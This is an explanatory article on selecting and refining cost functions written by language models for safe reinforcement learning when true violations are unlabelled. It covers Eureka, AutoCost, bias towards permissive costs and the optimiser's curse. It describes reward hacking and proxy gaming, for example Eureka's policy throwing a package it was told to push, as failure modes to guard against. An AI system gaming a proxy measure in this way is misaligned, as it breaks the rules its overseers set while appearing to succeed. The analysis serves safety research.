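# Choosing and refining machine-written cost functions when true violations are not labelled

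## What is being chosen, and what is unknown when violations are not labelled?

In safe reinforcement learning, a cost function is a short program that signals to a learning agent when it has broken a rule. Engineers have traditionally written these programs by hand, one for each rule and each environment. A large language model can also write them from a sentence of plain English, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, describe themselves as the first to have used one to do so. The model tends to write a somewhat different program each time, and some are wrong, so somebody has to compare several versions and keep the best. This is straightforward with a trusted record of which states break the rule, but without one it is much harder to say what "best" should mean.

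Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the *state* (for a small wheeled robot, its speed and whatever its sensors detect nearby), takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*, which measures progress on its task. A *policy* is a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward along its trajectories.

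Safe reinforcement learning adds prohibitions and usually keeps them apart from the reward. The standard formalism is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward function R, a cost function C and a discount factor γ, which makes later steps count for less. From these follow two totals for any policy π:

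J_R(π) = expected sum over time steps t of γ^t · R(s_t, a_t)

J_C(π) = expected sum over time steps t of γ^t · C(s_t, a_t)

The agent must find a policy π that maximises the task return J_R(π) while keeping the total cost J_C(π) at or below a budget d. If every offending step has a cost of 1 and nothing is discounted, a budget of 25 allows an average of up to 25 such steps per episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this budget in its benchmark runs. Stricter applications set the budget to zero.

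### A rule as a few lines of code

Take the rule "stay at least 0.3 m from a hazard", and a robot like those in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used simulator for this kind of research. The robot has a ring of sixteen simulated lidar readings for hazards. Each reading expresses closeness and not distance: 0 means that nothing lies within 3 m in that direction, 1 means that the object overlaps the robot, and an object d metres away gives (3 − d)/3. A correct cost function then needs only this:

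```python
def cost(hazard_lidar):
    closeness = max(hazard_lidar)         # between 0 and 1
    distance = 3.0 * (1.0 - closeness)    # in metres
    return 1 if distance < 0.3 else 0
```

Human-written versions look much the same. In the OmniSafe (2023) library, the cost for hazards is 1.0 when the robot comes within 0.2 m of a hazard's centre and 0.0 otherwise. An optional variant grows with the depth of the intrusion. Machine-written versions look similar. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) prints the code that GPT o4-mini wrote for a rule with the same 0.3 m limit. The code tests whether any hazard reading has reached 0.90, which is the correct conversion of that limit.

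The conversion is easy to get wrong. Suppose a language model answers the same request four times, and the four candidates differ only in how close the robot must be to a hazard before the program returns 1. Candidate A calculates the threshold as 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 and compares the raw reading with it, without dividing by the sensor's range. No reading exceeds 1, so A never flags anything. Candidate B converts 0.3 m to a tenth of the range, then treats that tenth as metres. Candidate C is the program above. Candidate D adds a generous margin.

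| Candidate | Flags a state when the hazard is | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | every state nearer than 0.3 m | none |
| B | nearer than 0.1 m | states from 0.1 m up to 0.3 m | none |
| C | nearer than 0.3 m | none | none |
| D | nearer than 0.6 m | none | states from 0.3 m up to 0.6 m |

A *miss* is a real violation that the candidate does not flag, and a *false alarm* is a permitted state that it does flag. All four programs run without error and return numbers of the right type, so they would all pass an ordinary software check. A false alarm is not always a mistake. Xue and colleagues deliberately ask their language model for some caution, and the hazard threshold moved from 0.3 m to 0.6 m and then down to 0.45 m in successive versions of the code quoted above. The extra margin still produces false alarms under the written rule.

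How often a candidate errs depends on where the robot goes. On a recording of a cautious robot that never comes within a metre of anything, A, B, C and D agree on every state. They differ only at distances below 0.6 m, so a recording with few states in that range gives little evidence about which of them is right.

Real candidates can also fail in ways that no threshold in the table captures. One task that Xue and colleagues studied forbids a simulated walking robot to exceed a speed of 2.3415. The observation contains only the speed at the end of each time step, but the robot may break the limit in the middle of a step. A machine-written program that flagged any speed above 95% of the limit, which is stricter than the text required, still missed 2 of 100 known violations. With a 10% margin it missed one. Other rules can't be checked from a single state. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu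 and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as a ban on touching lava more than three times, or on driving after drinking wine. The cost function for such a rule has to take in the trajectory so far, and a candidate that uses only the current state will miss violations whatever thresholds it sets.

### Three quantities and one that nobody can read off

Three totals, often confused, describe a policy trained on a candidate cost function. The *reported cost* is the total that the candidate assigns to the policy's trajectories. The *true cost* is the total that a cost function that matched the rule exactly would assign to the same trajectories. The *task return* is the total reward the policy earned, excluding cost.

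Anyone with a simulator can measure the reported cost and the task return by running the policy a few dozen times and adding up the numbers. Measuring the true cost requires *violation labels*, which are trusted records of whether a given state or trajectory breaks the rule.

A policy can have a low reported cost and still break the rule. With a budget of zero and competent training, the policies from A, B, C and D all have a reported cost of zero. Those from C and D do keep the rule, but the policy from B may spend its time 0.2 m from hazards, and the policy from A may drive straight through them. A low reported cost shows that training succeeded in satisfying the program. It is evidence that the policy keeps the rule only to the extent that the program is already right.

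The benchmark results of Ji and colleagues give an idea of the size of the gap. In one of their tasks a small car drives to a series of goals among hazards. PPO, a standard learning algorithm that optimises reward alone, reached a return of 32.57 with a cost of 58.91, more than twice the limit of 25. A variant of PPO that penalises the simulator's built-in cost earned 14.57 and kept the cost to 9.84. An agent that trains on candidate A is in the position of plain PPO, because a cost that is always zero never alters what it learns. Its reported cost would be 0, and its true cost would presumably be somewhere near 59. (The built-in hazard cost is not the 0.3 m rule, so the figure is only a guide.)

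### Why the labels are missing

The figure of 58.91 is available because the simulator counts violations itself. Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page shows that every simulation step returns a cost alongside the reward, and the user keeps a running total of each. *Safe CoR* (2024), a paper on learning safe behaviour from demonstrations, notes that Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, differs from typical environments in supplying a cost function. The range of built-in costs is also small. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, has five kinds: collision with or entry into hazards, excessive speed, excessive height, contact of a restricted limb with the ground, and departure from a permitted region.

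A rule outside the menu has no counter, even when the simulator models everything the rule is about. At the first level with hazards in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the scene contains a vase and the robot has lidar readings for it, but hitting the vase does not change the recorded cost. A counter for a similar rule does not help much. If the counter registers a violation at 0.2 m, as the one in OmniSafe does, it registers no violation for states between 0.2 m and 0.3 m, all of which break the example rule. If its output were used as labels, candidate C would appear to raise false alarms.

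Outside benchmarks, the rule often exists only as text. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the classical setting, where the cost function and budget are given, with one where the environment provides only a written constraint. One of its test environments uses rules drawn from the UK Highway Code. A rule like "keep left unless overtaking" depends on context, differs between countries and changes over time. Dong and colleagues similarly object that hand-written cost functions require domain expertise and rarely carry over to a new task, even when the constraint is much the same.

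In many settings, collecting violations for people to label would mean allowing the events everyone is trying to avoid. Xue and colleagues describe how a robot's operator typically halts it whenever it gets close to an obstacle, so the log contains many interrupted approaches and hardly any collisions. Some of the final states in such a log count as permitted only because the robot has not yet hit the obstacle, although its momentum would have carried it there a moment later. Their method, PROCO, therefore assumes a dataset with no unsafe states and, at most, a separate set of 100 unsafe transitions.

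Most of what researchers know about the unlabelled setting comes from experiments where the experimenters had labels but hid them. Wang, Fang and colleagues, for example, trained every agent on costs inferred from language and used the environment's true violation signals only for evaluation. This is a sensible design, and it is hard to see how else to test a method, but it means the published evidence leans towards rules for which somebody had already written code that counts violations correctly. Those rules are probably easier to turn into code.

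### The selection problem

Let c_1, …, c_K be the candidates and let c_true be the cost that a perfect reading of the rule would assign. Write J_k for the total cost according to candidate c_k, and J_true for the total according to c_true. For each k, training produces a policy π_k that aims for the highest J_R(π_k) subject to J_k(π_k) ≤ d. The selection problem is then:

choose k to maximise J_R(π_k) subject to J_true(π_k) ≤ d, without observing J_true.

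*E2CFD* states a similar problem. Its "cost design problem" is to find, for a given constrained Markov decision process, training procedure and fitness score F, the cost function whose trained policy gets the highest F. For an ordinary safety budget d, F equals J_R(π) if J_C(π) ≤ d, and a large negative number otherwise. This is a reasonable definition of the goal, but its usefulness depends on which cost is used to compute J_C. Using the true cost ranks the candidates properly but requires labels. Using each candidate's own cost removes that requirement, but then candidate A passes the safety test no matter what its policy does. Eureka, which searches for reward code in a similar loop, avoids this problem because it has a trusted score of the task.

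A loop without labels can measure each return J_R(π_k) and each reported cost J_k(π_k). It can also rescore any recorded trajectory with any other candidate, which gives J_j(π_k) for every pair j and k. None of these numbers depends on c_true. If the person who wrote "0.3 m" had meant to write 0.1 m, every return and reported cost would be the same, but B would now be the correct program and C would be overcautious. A selection method that uses only these numbers, however many it has, must pick the same candidate in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. To do better, it needs some input that varies with the rule itself, such as the rule's wording or somebody's judgement about particular states.

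## How does Eureka-style search choose code, and which of its parts does a cost search lack?

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward functions as code. It generates programs, trains a policy on each, keeps the best program and asks the language model to improve it. Much of the later work on machine-written reward code starts from this loop. The loop is an obvious template for a search over cost code, but it depends on a trusted score for every policy, which a cost search lacks when true violations are not labelled.

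### One run of Eureka

A run starts from the simulated environment's source code and a one-sentence description of the task. A script cuts the code down to the parts that define the state and action variables. The prompt to GPT-4 therefore includes variables such as `fingertip_pos`, but not the simulator's internals or any existing reward code. The rest of the prompt is generic advice, including a request that the reward program return each component of the reward as well as the total.

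GPT-4 then writes 16 reward programs independently. Some of them crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch contained at least one program that ran. Even if each program had an 80% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about 3% of the time.

The learning algorithm PPO trains a separate policy for each working program. A *fitness function*, F, then scores each policy. In the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks that Ma and colleagues used, F records whether the robot succeeded. In their other nine tasks, F varies by task. For a four-legged robot called Ant, for example, it is forward speed. In each round, Eureka selects the program whose policy has the highest F.

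The next step is *reward reflection*, an automatic text summary of how training went. It lists the values of every reward component and of F at several checkpoints. F alone can show that a program did badly, but not which component was at fault. The winning program and its reflection go into the next prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. After five rounds, the run returns the best program. Ma and colleagues repeat the whole run five times per task because any single search can get stuck, so one task can involve 400 programs and almost as many trained policies. This is practical because their simulator, IsaacGym, speeds up training by up to three orders of magnitude.

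*EUREKA* prints an example in which GPT-4 revises a program that rewards a robot hand for turning an object towards a target orientation. GPT-4 changes a constant, puts one term into a bounded form and adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast. For a rotation speed v above 0.5, the printed penalty is exp(−5(v − 0.5)). This is backwards, because the penalty shrinks as the speed rises, from close to 1 just above the threshold to below 0.01 at a speed of 1.5. In a reward search, an error like this does little harm as long as the hand still turns the object, because F measures the turning. In a cost function for the rule "do not spin the object faster than 0.5", the same line would penalise the worst violations least.

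### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues take their formal statement of the task from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2010). In the tidier notation of Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, with the learning algorithm written into the tuple, a *reward design problem* is

P = ⟨M, 𝓡, 𝒜, F⟩

M is the environment without a reward: its states, its actions and the probabilities of moving between states. 𝓡 is the set of possible reward functions. 𝒜 is the learning algorithm, which turns a reward function R into a policy 𝒜(R). F assigns a real number to any policy. The aim is to find

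R* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises F(𝒜(R)).

In Eureka's version, the designer can access F only by submitting a policy and receiving its evaluation under the "ground truth reward function". The designer does not need to know how F works, but the definition is based on the assumption that F is correct.

This assumption is reasonable for many reward problems. For example, one line of code can check whether a cube has reached its target. That check is a poor training signal, though, because an agent that starts out moving at random hardly ever succeeds and so gets almost no feedback. Eureka searches for a richer reward that leads the agent to an outcome somebody can already check.

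The cost problem has the same form, with cost functions as the candidates and F as the fitness score from *E2CFD*, which is computed from the true cost. But the true cost is what the search is supposed to produce, and anyone who already had it as code could train on it directly. A person could replace F by watching each policy and marking its violations, but at Eureka's scale this would mean reviewing hundreds of policies for a single rule.

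Ma and colleagues note that F "may not be available in the first place" in many open-ended tasks, and that it may not match what people want even when it is. In one test, a person's written comments replaced the automatic reflection and guided a simulated humanoid in learning to run. Of 20 people who compared videos, a large majority preferred the resulting gait to that of the best F-driven reward, although the preferred gait was somewhat slower.

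### What the 2023 results showed, and what came later

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since their breakdown has Eureka equal to or better than the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. The comparison otherwise favoured the experts, because they were the researchers who had designed the tasks and the PPO settings had been tuned to suit their rewards.

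Two further experiments show that feedback on the reward components and repeated rewriting both contributed to the gains. When the feedback contained only the values of F, the average normalised score on the nine-task group fell by 28.6%. Sampling 32 programs at once did worse than two rounds of 16, so the benefit of rewriting did not come only from extra samples. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a newer language model and a different search. On a pen-handling task, five rounds of four programs gave a success rate of 0.60, while a single round of 16 gave 0.39.

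Some of Eureka's successful reward programs looked nothing like an expert's. A few correlated negatively with the human reward for the same task, yet the policies trained on them scored much higher than those trained on the human reward. A reviewer comparing the two programs could easily have discarded the better one. Eureka could keep it because its policy scored well on the fitness function F, and a search without F would need another way to judge such a program.

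Later researchers have mostly tried to make the search more efficient. Gao and colleagues describe Eureka as a greedy algorithm because it carries forward only the best program of each batch. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, object that retraining a policy from scratch for every candidate is burdensome. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R*, keep a population of reward programs, split them into modules and swap modules between programs during the search. They tune the numerical parameters separately, using trajectory comparisons on which several machine-written critics agree.

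*RF-Agent* arranges all the programs in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which one to develop next. The choice depends on the F scores found along each branch, how often the search has visited that branch, and the language model's estimate of how promising the program is, which is given less weight as the search goes on. *R2E* prompts the language model to take three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs, and combining good programs. It keeps the five best programs found so far in a shared pool.

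*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward modules instead of whole programs. Part of a module's credit comes from the correlation between its values and the performance curve during training. If no new version comes close enough to the best score so far, the search goes back to the previous pool.

The reported gains are real but uneven across tasks. Chang and colleagues tested three methods on six IsaacGym tasks, with Qwen3-Max writing all the programs and a budget of 80 candidates. On a scale where the human reward scores 1, Eureka averaged 1.46, RF-Agent 2.15 and their own method 2.49. One cabinet-opening task accounts for more than half of the 2.49 because the human reward does so poorly on it. Without that task, the averages are about 1.13, 1.26 and 1.36.

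Liu and colleagues report improvements of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation over the best earlier method. However, when they reran Eureka with the recent model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Eureka had the best mean on five of the ten manipulation tasks and their own method had the best on two. On three test tasks, their method kept 40.9% of its full performance when they replaced the language model with the older GPT-4o, and 73.2% when they removed the module pool. On this limited evidence, the choice of language model matters more than this refinement of the search.

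All three of these 2026 searches still depend on F. Chang and colleagues state that the learning agent never receives the task metric and that only the outer loop uses it, to select rewards. Two other projects changed the score itself. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks whose goals are hard to put into numbers, so it has people judge the behaviour and ranks the candidates with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. In slides on the same work, Hazra and Sygkounas (2025) list a fitness function as "required" for Eureka and "not required" for their own method, though human ratings serve the same purpose there.

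Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replace F with a score that a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, assigns from videos of the policy. Their reason bears directly on prohibitions. They instructed a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package. The benchmark's success test counted this as success because it checks only the outcome, even though "maintain contact" is in effect a constraint.

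Across four humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies scored 0.47 for following the instructions, against 0.70 for those of Lee and colleagues, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. These scores came from a vision-language model (GPT-4.1), and the search also used one (GPT-5), so they are weaker evidence than a human evaluation would be. The thrown package shows the problem without relying on these scores. F corrects only the mistakes it measures, and a success test may not measure whether a rule was broken.

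### AutoCost, a search with true costs

People were searching over cost functions before language models wrote them. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) began with the observation that two standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, kept breaking the rules of the Safety Gym benchmark even with a cost budget of zero. CPO restricts each policy update so that the estimated cost stays within budget, and PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training.

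He and colleagues suspected that the cost function was at fault, because a typical one is zero until the robot has already broken the rule and so gives no warning. They first tried fixes by hand. Setting the cost budget to −1 brought CPO to zero violations with a large loss of reward, but did not help PPO-Lagrangian. Adding a cost for every step towards the nearest obstacle worked fairly well for PPO-Lagrangian but ruined CPO's task performance.

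They then automated the search. Each candidate is a tiny neural network with eight lidar readings as input, four hidden units and one output, which makes 41 adjustable numbers. The network's output, the *intrinsic cost*, is added to the simulator's own *extrinsic cost*. With θ standing for the 41 numbers, the problem is

minimise J_ex(π_θ) over θ, where π_θ maximises J_R(π) subject to J_ex+θ(π) ≤ d.

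J_ex is the total extrinsic cost, and J_ex+θ is the combined total of the two costs. The extrinsic cost serves as the true cost here, and it appears in both the constraint that the agent trains on and the score that ranks the candidates.

The search starts with 50 random networks. For each network, He and colleagues train one agent with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian, then average the two agents' extrinsic costs. They keep the five networks with the lowest average cost or, if more than five reach zero violations, the five of those with the highest task return. Random changes to the numbers in these five networks produce the next generation. The full search took about 54 hours on a machine with two graphics cards.

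No network in the first generation reached zero violations, but more and more did in later ones. With the final choice, which He and colleagues call IC4SRL, both algorithms reached zero violations on the task used for the search and on three new combinations of task and obstacle. It also worked with a simulated car. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations while still doing the task, because CPO failed to learn that task with or without the added cost. IC4SRL also lowered task return. A map of the network's output shows that it learned to put an extra margin around each hazard. A wide margin set by hand also eliminated violations, but with much less reward.

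In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained agents on IC4SRL alone, without the extrinsic cost. These agents broke the rules much less often than agents trained on the extrinsic cost alone, but neither algorithm reached zero violations. He and colleagues suggest that violations remained because the search had tested the network only as an addition to the simulator's cost.

The experiment is also easier than a search without violation labels would be, because it used the true cost to select the network and removed it only from the training that followed. A search without labels would have no true cost at either stage, and *AutoCost* gives no evidence of how well such a search would do.

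### Which parts carry over to cost code

| Step | Search for reward code | Search for cost code | Needs violation labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Task description and environment code | Written rule and environment code | No |
| Sampling | 16 reward programs | 16 cost programs | No |
| Training | Maximise the candidate reward | Maximise the fixed task reward within the candidate's budget | No |
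| Scoring | F, such as success rate | Task return, if the true cost is within budget | Yes |
| Reflection | Reward components and F during training | Cost components, reported cost, task return and true cost | Only for the true cost |
| Choosing what to rewrite | Program with the highest F | Program with the highest F | Yes |
| Keeping the best across rounds and restarts | Highest F | Highest F | Yes |

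The first three steps need only small changes. The environment code should leave out any built-in cost for a similar rule, or the language model may copy it with the wrong threshold. The code must also expose the variables that the rule is about, which is a real limit. For example, the walking robot that Xue and colleagues studied could exceed its speed limit between observations, and more samples would not reveal the missing speeds. Programs that crash are discarded as before, but this would not remove any of the four hazard programs in the earlier example.

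A cost search can use only part of Eureka's reflection step. The feedback can still include how a cost component changed during training, how often the program flagged a state and what return the policy earned. It can't include whether the flagged states were violations, so the language model can't tell whether a rise or fall in these numbers is an improvement.

Every step from scoring onwards depends on F, as do most of the later refinements. *R2E* needs F to fill its pool, *RF-Agent* to value the branches of its tree, and *MLREF* to assign credit to its modules and decide when to backtrack. None of them provides a substitute for violation labels.

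Ranking candidates by reported cost, the most tempting replacement, can go badly wrong, as *AutoCost* shows. While agents trained with IC4SRL, the combined cost they were trying to reduce never reached zero, although their actual violations did. A search using reported cost would therefore have scored the working network worse. Candidate A from the hazard example would have tied with every other candidate whose policy had a reported cost of zero, and AutoCost's rule for ties would then have picked the one with the highest task return.

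## Why does choosing by task return favour permissive cost functions?

Once every candidate's policy has a reported cost within budget, the obvious way to rank the candidates is by task return. This exposes cost functions so strict that the robot can't do its job, but it also favours *permissive* cost functions, which miss real violations, because a robot with fewer prohibitions has more ways to earn reward.

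### Fewer prohibitions cannot lower the best return

Let V(c) be the highest return that any policy can earn while staying within the budget d according to a cost function c:

V(c) = max J_R(π) over all policies π with J_c(π) ≤ d

If candidate c_1 never returns a larger number than candidate c_2 for the same state and action, then V(c_1) ≥ V(c_2).

1. Any policy π produces the same trajectories whichever program scores them. At every step c_1 charges no more than c_2, so the totals satisfy J_1(π) ≤ J_2(π).
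2. If J_2(π) ≤ d, then J_1(π) ≤ d as well. Every policy within budget under c_2 is therefore within budget under c_1.
3. The maximum V(c_1) covers all the policies that V(c_2) covers, and perhaps some others. Extra options can't lower a maximum.

*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) applies the same argument to medical treatments and maintenance schedules. It shows that tolerating a higher probability of overspending never lowers the best achievable outcome.

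The proof holds whichever of the two programs is correct. The extreme case is a program that never flags anything. Costs are never negative, so this program's constant zero is the lowest possible cost function, and its V is the highest return any policy can earn on the task. Other candidates can at best tie with it.

When the budget is zero, a program's effect depends only on which states it flags. With a larger budget, the size of the number it returns for them matters too. If the budget is meant to allow 25 violations, a program that flags exactly the right steps but returns 0.5 instead of 1 for each will allow 50.

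A second result applies to candidates that are stricter than the correct program in some states and laxer in others. V(c_true) is the best return a policy can earn without breaking the rule. If V(c_k) is greater than V(c_true), the best policy under c_k must therefore break the rule.

If one candidate is correct and training finds the best policy for each, the candidate with the highest return either ties with the correct one or has a policy that breaks the rule. Comparing a policy's return with the correct candidate's return, V(c_true), would be a good test for violations, but finding V(c_true) requires the true cost.

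### Four routes past a hazard

This example again uses the rule "stay at least 0.3 m from a hazard", a budget of zero, and the four candidates A, B, C and D. The robot must reach a goal on the far side of a hazard and has four options.

| Behaviour | Nearest distance to the hazard | Task return | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.05 m | 10 | B, C, D |
| Closer pass | 0.2 m | 8 | C, D |
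| Detour | 0.45 m | 6 | D |
| Standing still | more than 0.6 m | 0 | none |

Training on each candidate gives the behaviour with the highest return among those that the candidate does not flag.

| Candidate | Resulting behaviour | Task return | Reported cost | Keeps the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (never flags) | Direct route | 10 | 0 | No |
| B (flags below 0.1 m) | Closer pass | 8 | 0 | No |
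| C (correct) | Detour | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| D (flags below 0.6 m) | Standing still | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Choosing by return rightly rejects D, whose robot never sets off, but it also ranks the correct program third, behind the two programs whose robots break the rule. Return is good evidence against cost functions whose false alarms get in the way of the task, but it also favours those that miss violations that help with the task.

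Repeating the search does not correct the mistake. A loop like Eureka's keeps the highest-scoring program found so far. With task return as the score, a search that began at D could move to C, then B, then A, and each step would look like progress. Once it had found A, no later program could displace it.

Misses that don't help with the task don't change the ranking. If a wall blocked the closer pass, B and C would both lead to the detour and tie at 6. B would still be wrong, and its error could matter if somebody moved the wall.

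### Why a candidate's own cost adds nothing

Without violation labels, one might try to compute the fitness score of Wang and colleagues for each policy π_k from the cost function that trained it. With −n as the large negative score for exceeding the budget, this gives:

F_self(k) = J_R(π_k) if J_k(π_k) ≤ d, and −n otherwise

But successful training makes every policy meet its own budget, so F_self(k) equals J_R(π_k) for every k and the ranking stays the same. In the example, subtracting the reported cost from the return or using it to break ties also changes nothing, because all four reported costs are zero.

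Reported cost does vary when training falls short, but then it tends to count against the better programs. Suppose training on C, the correct program, produces a robot that takes the detour but cuts inside 0.3 m on one run in twenty. C flags those runs, the reported cost rises above the budget of zero, and the score falls to −n. A checks nothing, so it can never report a positive cost or be rejected for exceeding the budget, whatever its robot does. This is a realistic worry, given that violations remained under a zero budget in the AutoCost experiments.

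Scoring A's policy with C's program would at least reveal a disagreement, although the disagreement alone would not show which program was right.

### When neither candidate is stricter

Real candidates often can't be ranked from lax to strict as A to D can. An arena might have two hazards of equal size, one beside the direct line to the goal and one in a far corner. Because of an indexing error, candidate E checks only the hazard in the corner, while candidate G checks only the one beside the line. Each candidate misses half of the violations drawn at random from the whole arena.

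The robot trained with G has to go round the hazard beside the line and gets a return of 6. It has no reason to visit the corner. The robot trained with E drives straight past the hazard and gets a return of 10. Choosing by return therefore selects E, although the two programs would score the same on an accuracy test using random states.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. They study problems in which an optimiser has to respect a constraint that nobody can write down exactly, such as the minimum pressure at each junction of a water network, so a learned model is used in its place. Engineers often add a safety margin wide enough to cover the model's error on, say, 90% of random inputs.

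In the proof's example, a decision is a pair of numbers u and v, each between 0 and 1, and the true constraint is u + v ≤ 1. The learned model omits u and checks only that v ≤ 1, so it underestimates the constrained quantity by exactly u. A margin of 0.9 covers this error for 90% of random pairs and tightens the check to v ≤ 0.1.

Now suppose that every user of the optimiser wants v to be large, so that every solution has v = 0.1. The optimiser returns u = 0 for users who also prefer a small u, and the sum of 0.1 is allowed. It returns u = 1 for users who prefer a large u, and the sum of 1.1 breaks the constraint. The share of solutions that break the constraint therefore equals the share of users who prefer a large u, which can be anything from none to all. A wider margin doesn't help, since with a margin of 0.99 the sum is still 1.01.

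In their experiments, a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the solutions the optimiser returned. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) likewise warns that optimisation can systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint.

These results concern a single learned constraint, which corresponds to training one policy on one cost function. Choosing among candidate cost functions by return adds another round of optimisation, which selects among their errors. Thind and colleagues propose adjusting the margin using a sample of the optimiser's own solutions, checked against the true constraint with a simulator or an experiment. This addresses the right quantity, but the checks are themselves violation labels, which are not available in the setting considered here.

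### How the bias grows with the number of candidates

Generating more candidates normally improves a search. Here it also raises the chance that at least one of them is wrong in a profitable way. Suppose that each candidate independently has a 10% chance of allowing a return above V(c_true). Among 16 candidates, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Whenever this happens, the candidate with the highest return has a policy that breaks the rule. With 80 candidates, the number in one full Eureka run, the chance would exceed 99.9%. (Later rounds rewrite earlier winners, so real candidates are not independent, and the figure is only a guide.)

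Decision analysts have studied, in a more general form, how far the winner's return overshoots. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described what they called the *optimiser's curse*. When someone estimates the values of several options, with errors that average zero for each option, and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out worse than its estimate on average. This happens because an option is more likely to be picked when its value has been overestimated.

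Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then i's estimate is at least as high as j's, and i's true value is at most j's, so i's overestimate is at least as large as j's. Since j's overestimate averages zero, i's averages zero or more.

Kim and Jang point out that the curse affects constraints as well as values. If a planner keeps only the options whose estimated cost is within budget, options with underestimated costs will be over-represented among those it keeps. An option that really exceeds the budget can then appear acceptable and be chosen.

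To apply this to cost functions, write the best return under each candidate as

V(c_k) = V(c_true) + e_k

The error e_k is positive when the candidate's mistakes let the robot earn more than the rule allows, and negative when they hold it back. Assume for illustration that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A candidate picked at random would then be neither permissive nor strict on average. The candidate with the highest return out of K would have an average error of roughly

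σ · Φ⁻¹((K − 0.375) / (K + 0.25))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. The formula is half of an approximation in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) for the average gap between the highest and lowest of K draws. Halving is correct because the curve is symmetric, as *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains. The last column below takes V(c_true) = 6 from the route example and sets σ to 1.

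| Candidates compared | Average error of the winner | Average return of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.0σ | 7.0 |
| 16 (one Eureka batch) | 1.8σ | 7.8 |
| 80 (one Eureka run) | 2.4σ | 8.4 |
| 400 (five runs) | 3.0σ | 9.0 |

Every point above 6 comes from breaking the rule. The growth slows as K rises, so the first batch causes most of the damage. The normal curve is only a convenient assumption, and in the route example errors cannot exceed 4 because no behaviour earns more than 10.

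The assumption that errors go both ways is important, and some evidence supports it. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) describes a small simulated test in which a planner had to reach a goal while avoiding a forbidden disc. When random noise corrupted the distances used in its constraints, the planner stopped short of the goal because it treated safe areas as dangerous. The same happened with a learned constraint whose training data covered only half the workspace. Violations came instead from an error in the planner's model of its own motion.

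Faulty constraints made the behaviour too cautious in this test, but that is not a counter-example, because nobody was choosing between constraints. A search that ranked them by return would discard those that left the robot stranded and keep any permissive ones. Even if a language model wrote mostly over-cautious programs, the search could still end with a permissive one.

The size of the bias also depends on how similar the candidates are. Smith and Winkler found that the curse weakens when the options' true values differ widely, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. Their original figures understated the curse in such cases, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects them. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first published. For three equal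 options, it is 0.85.

Cost functions are close to the equal case because all the candidates are attempts at the same rule on the same task. V(c_true) is therefore the same for all of them, and the differences in V come entirely from their errors.

The curse is weaker when candidates share errors. If every program made the same mistake, choosing between them could not make the error larger. This is likely when one language model answers the same prompt many times, but it helps little, because the shared mistake would remain whichever program was chosen.

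Running each policy for longer does not help either. Extra episodes average out luck in the measured return, but they do not correct a wrong threshold, which gives the same wrong answer every time. With real cost data from 349 participants and 17 strategies to choose from, Kim and Jang can guarantee with 95% confidence that a chosen strategy's probability of overspending is at most about 0.10 above the tolerated level. The margin grows only slowly with the number of strategies. But the guarantee depends on observing actual costs, which a search without labels cannot do.

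### Task return as a hackable proxy

*Reward hacking* is the usual name for what happens when an agent scores well on an imperfect measure and badly on what its designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Two reward functions R_1 and R_2 are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

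J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

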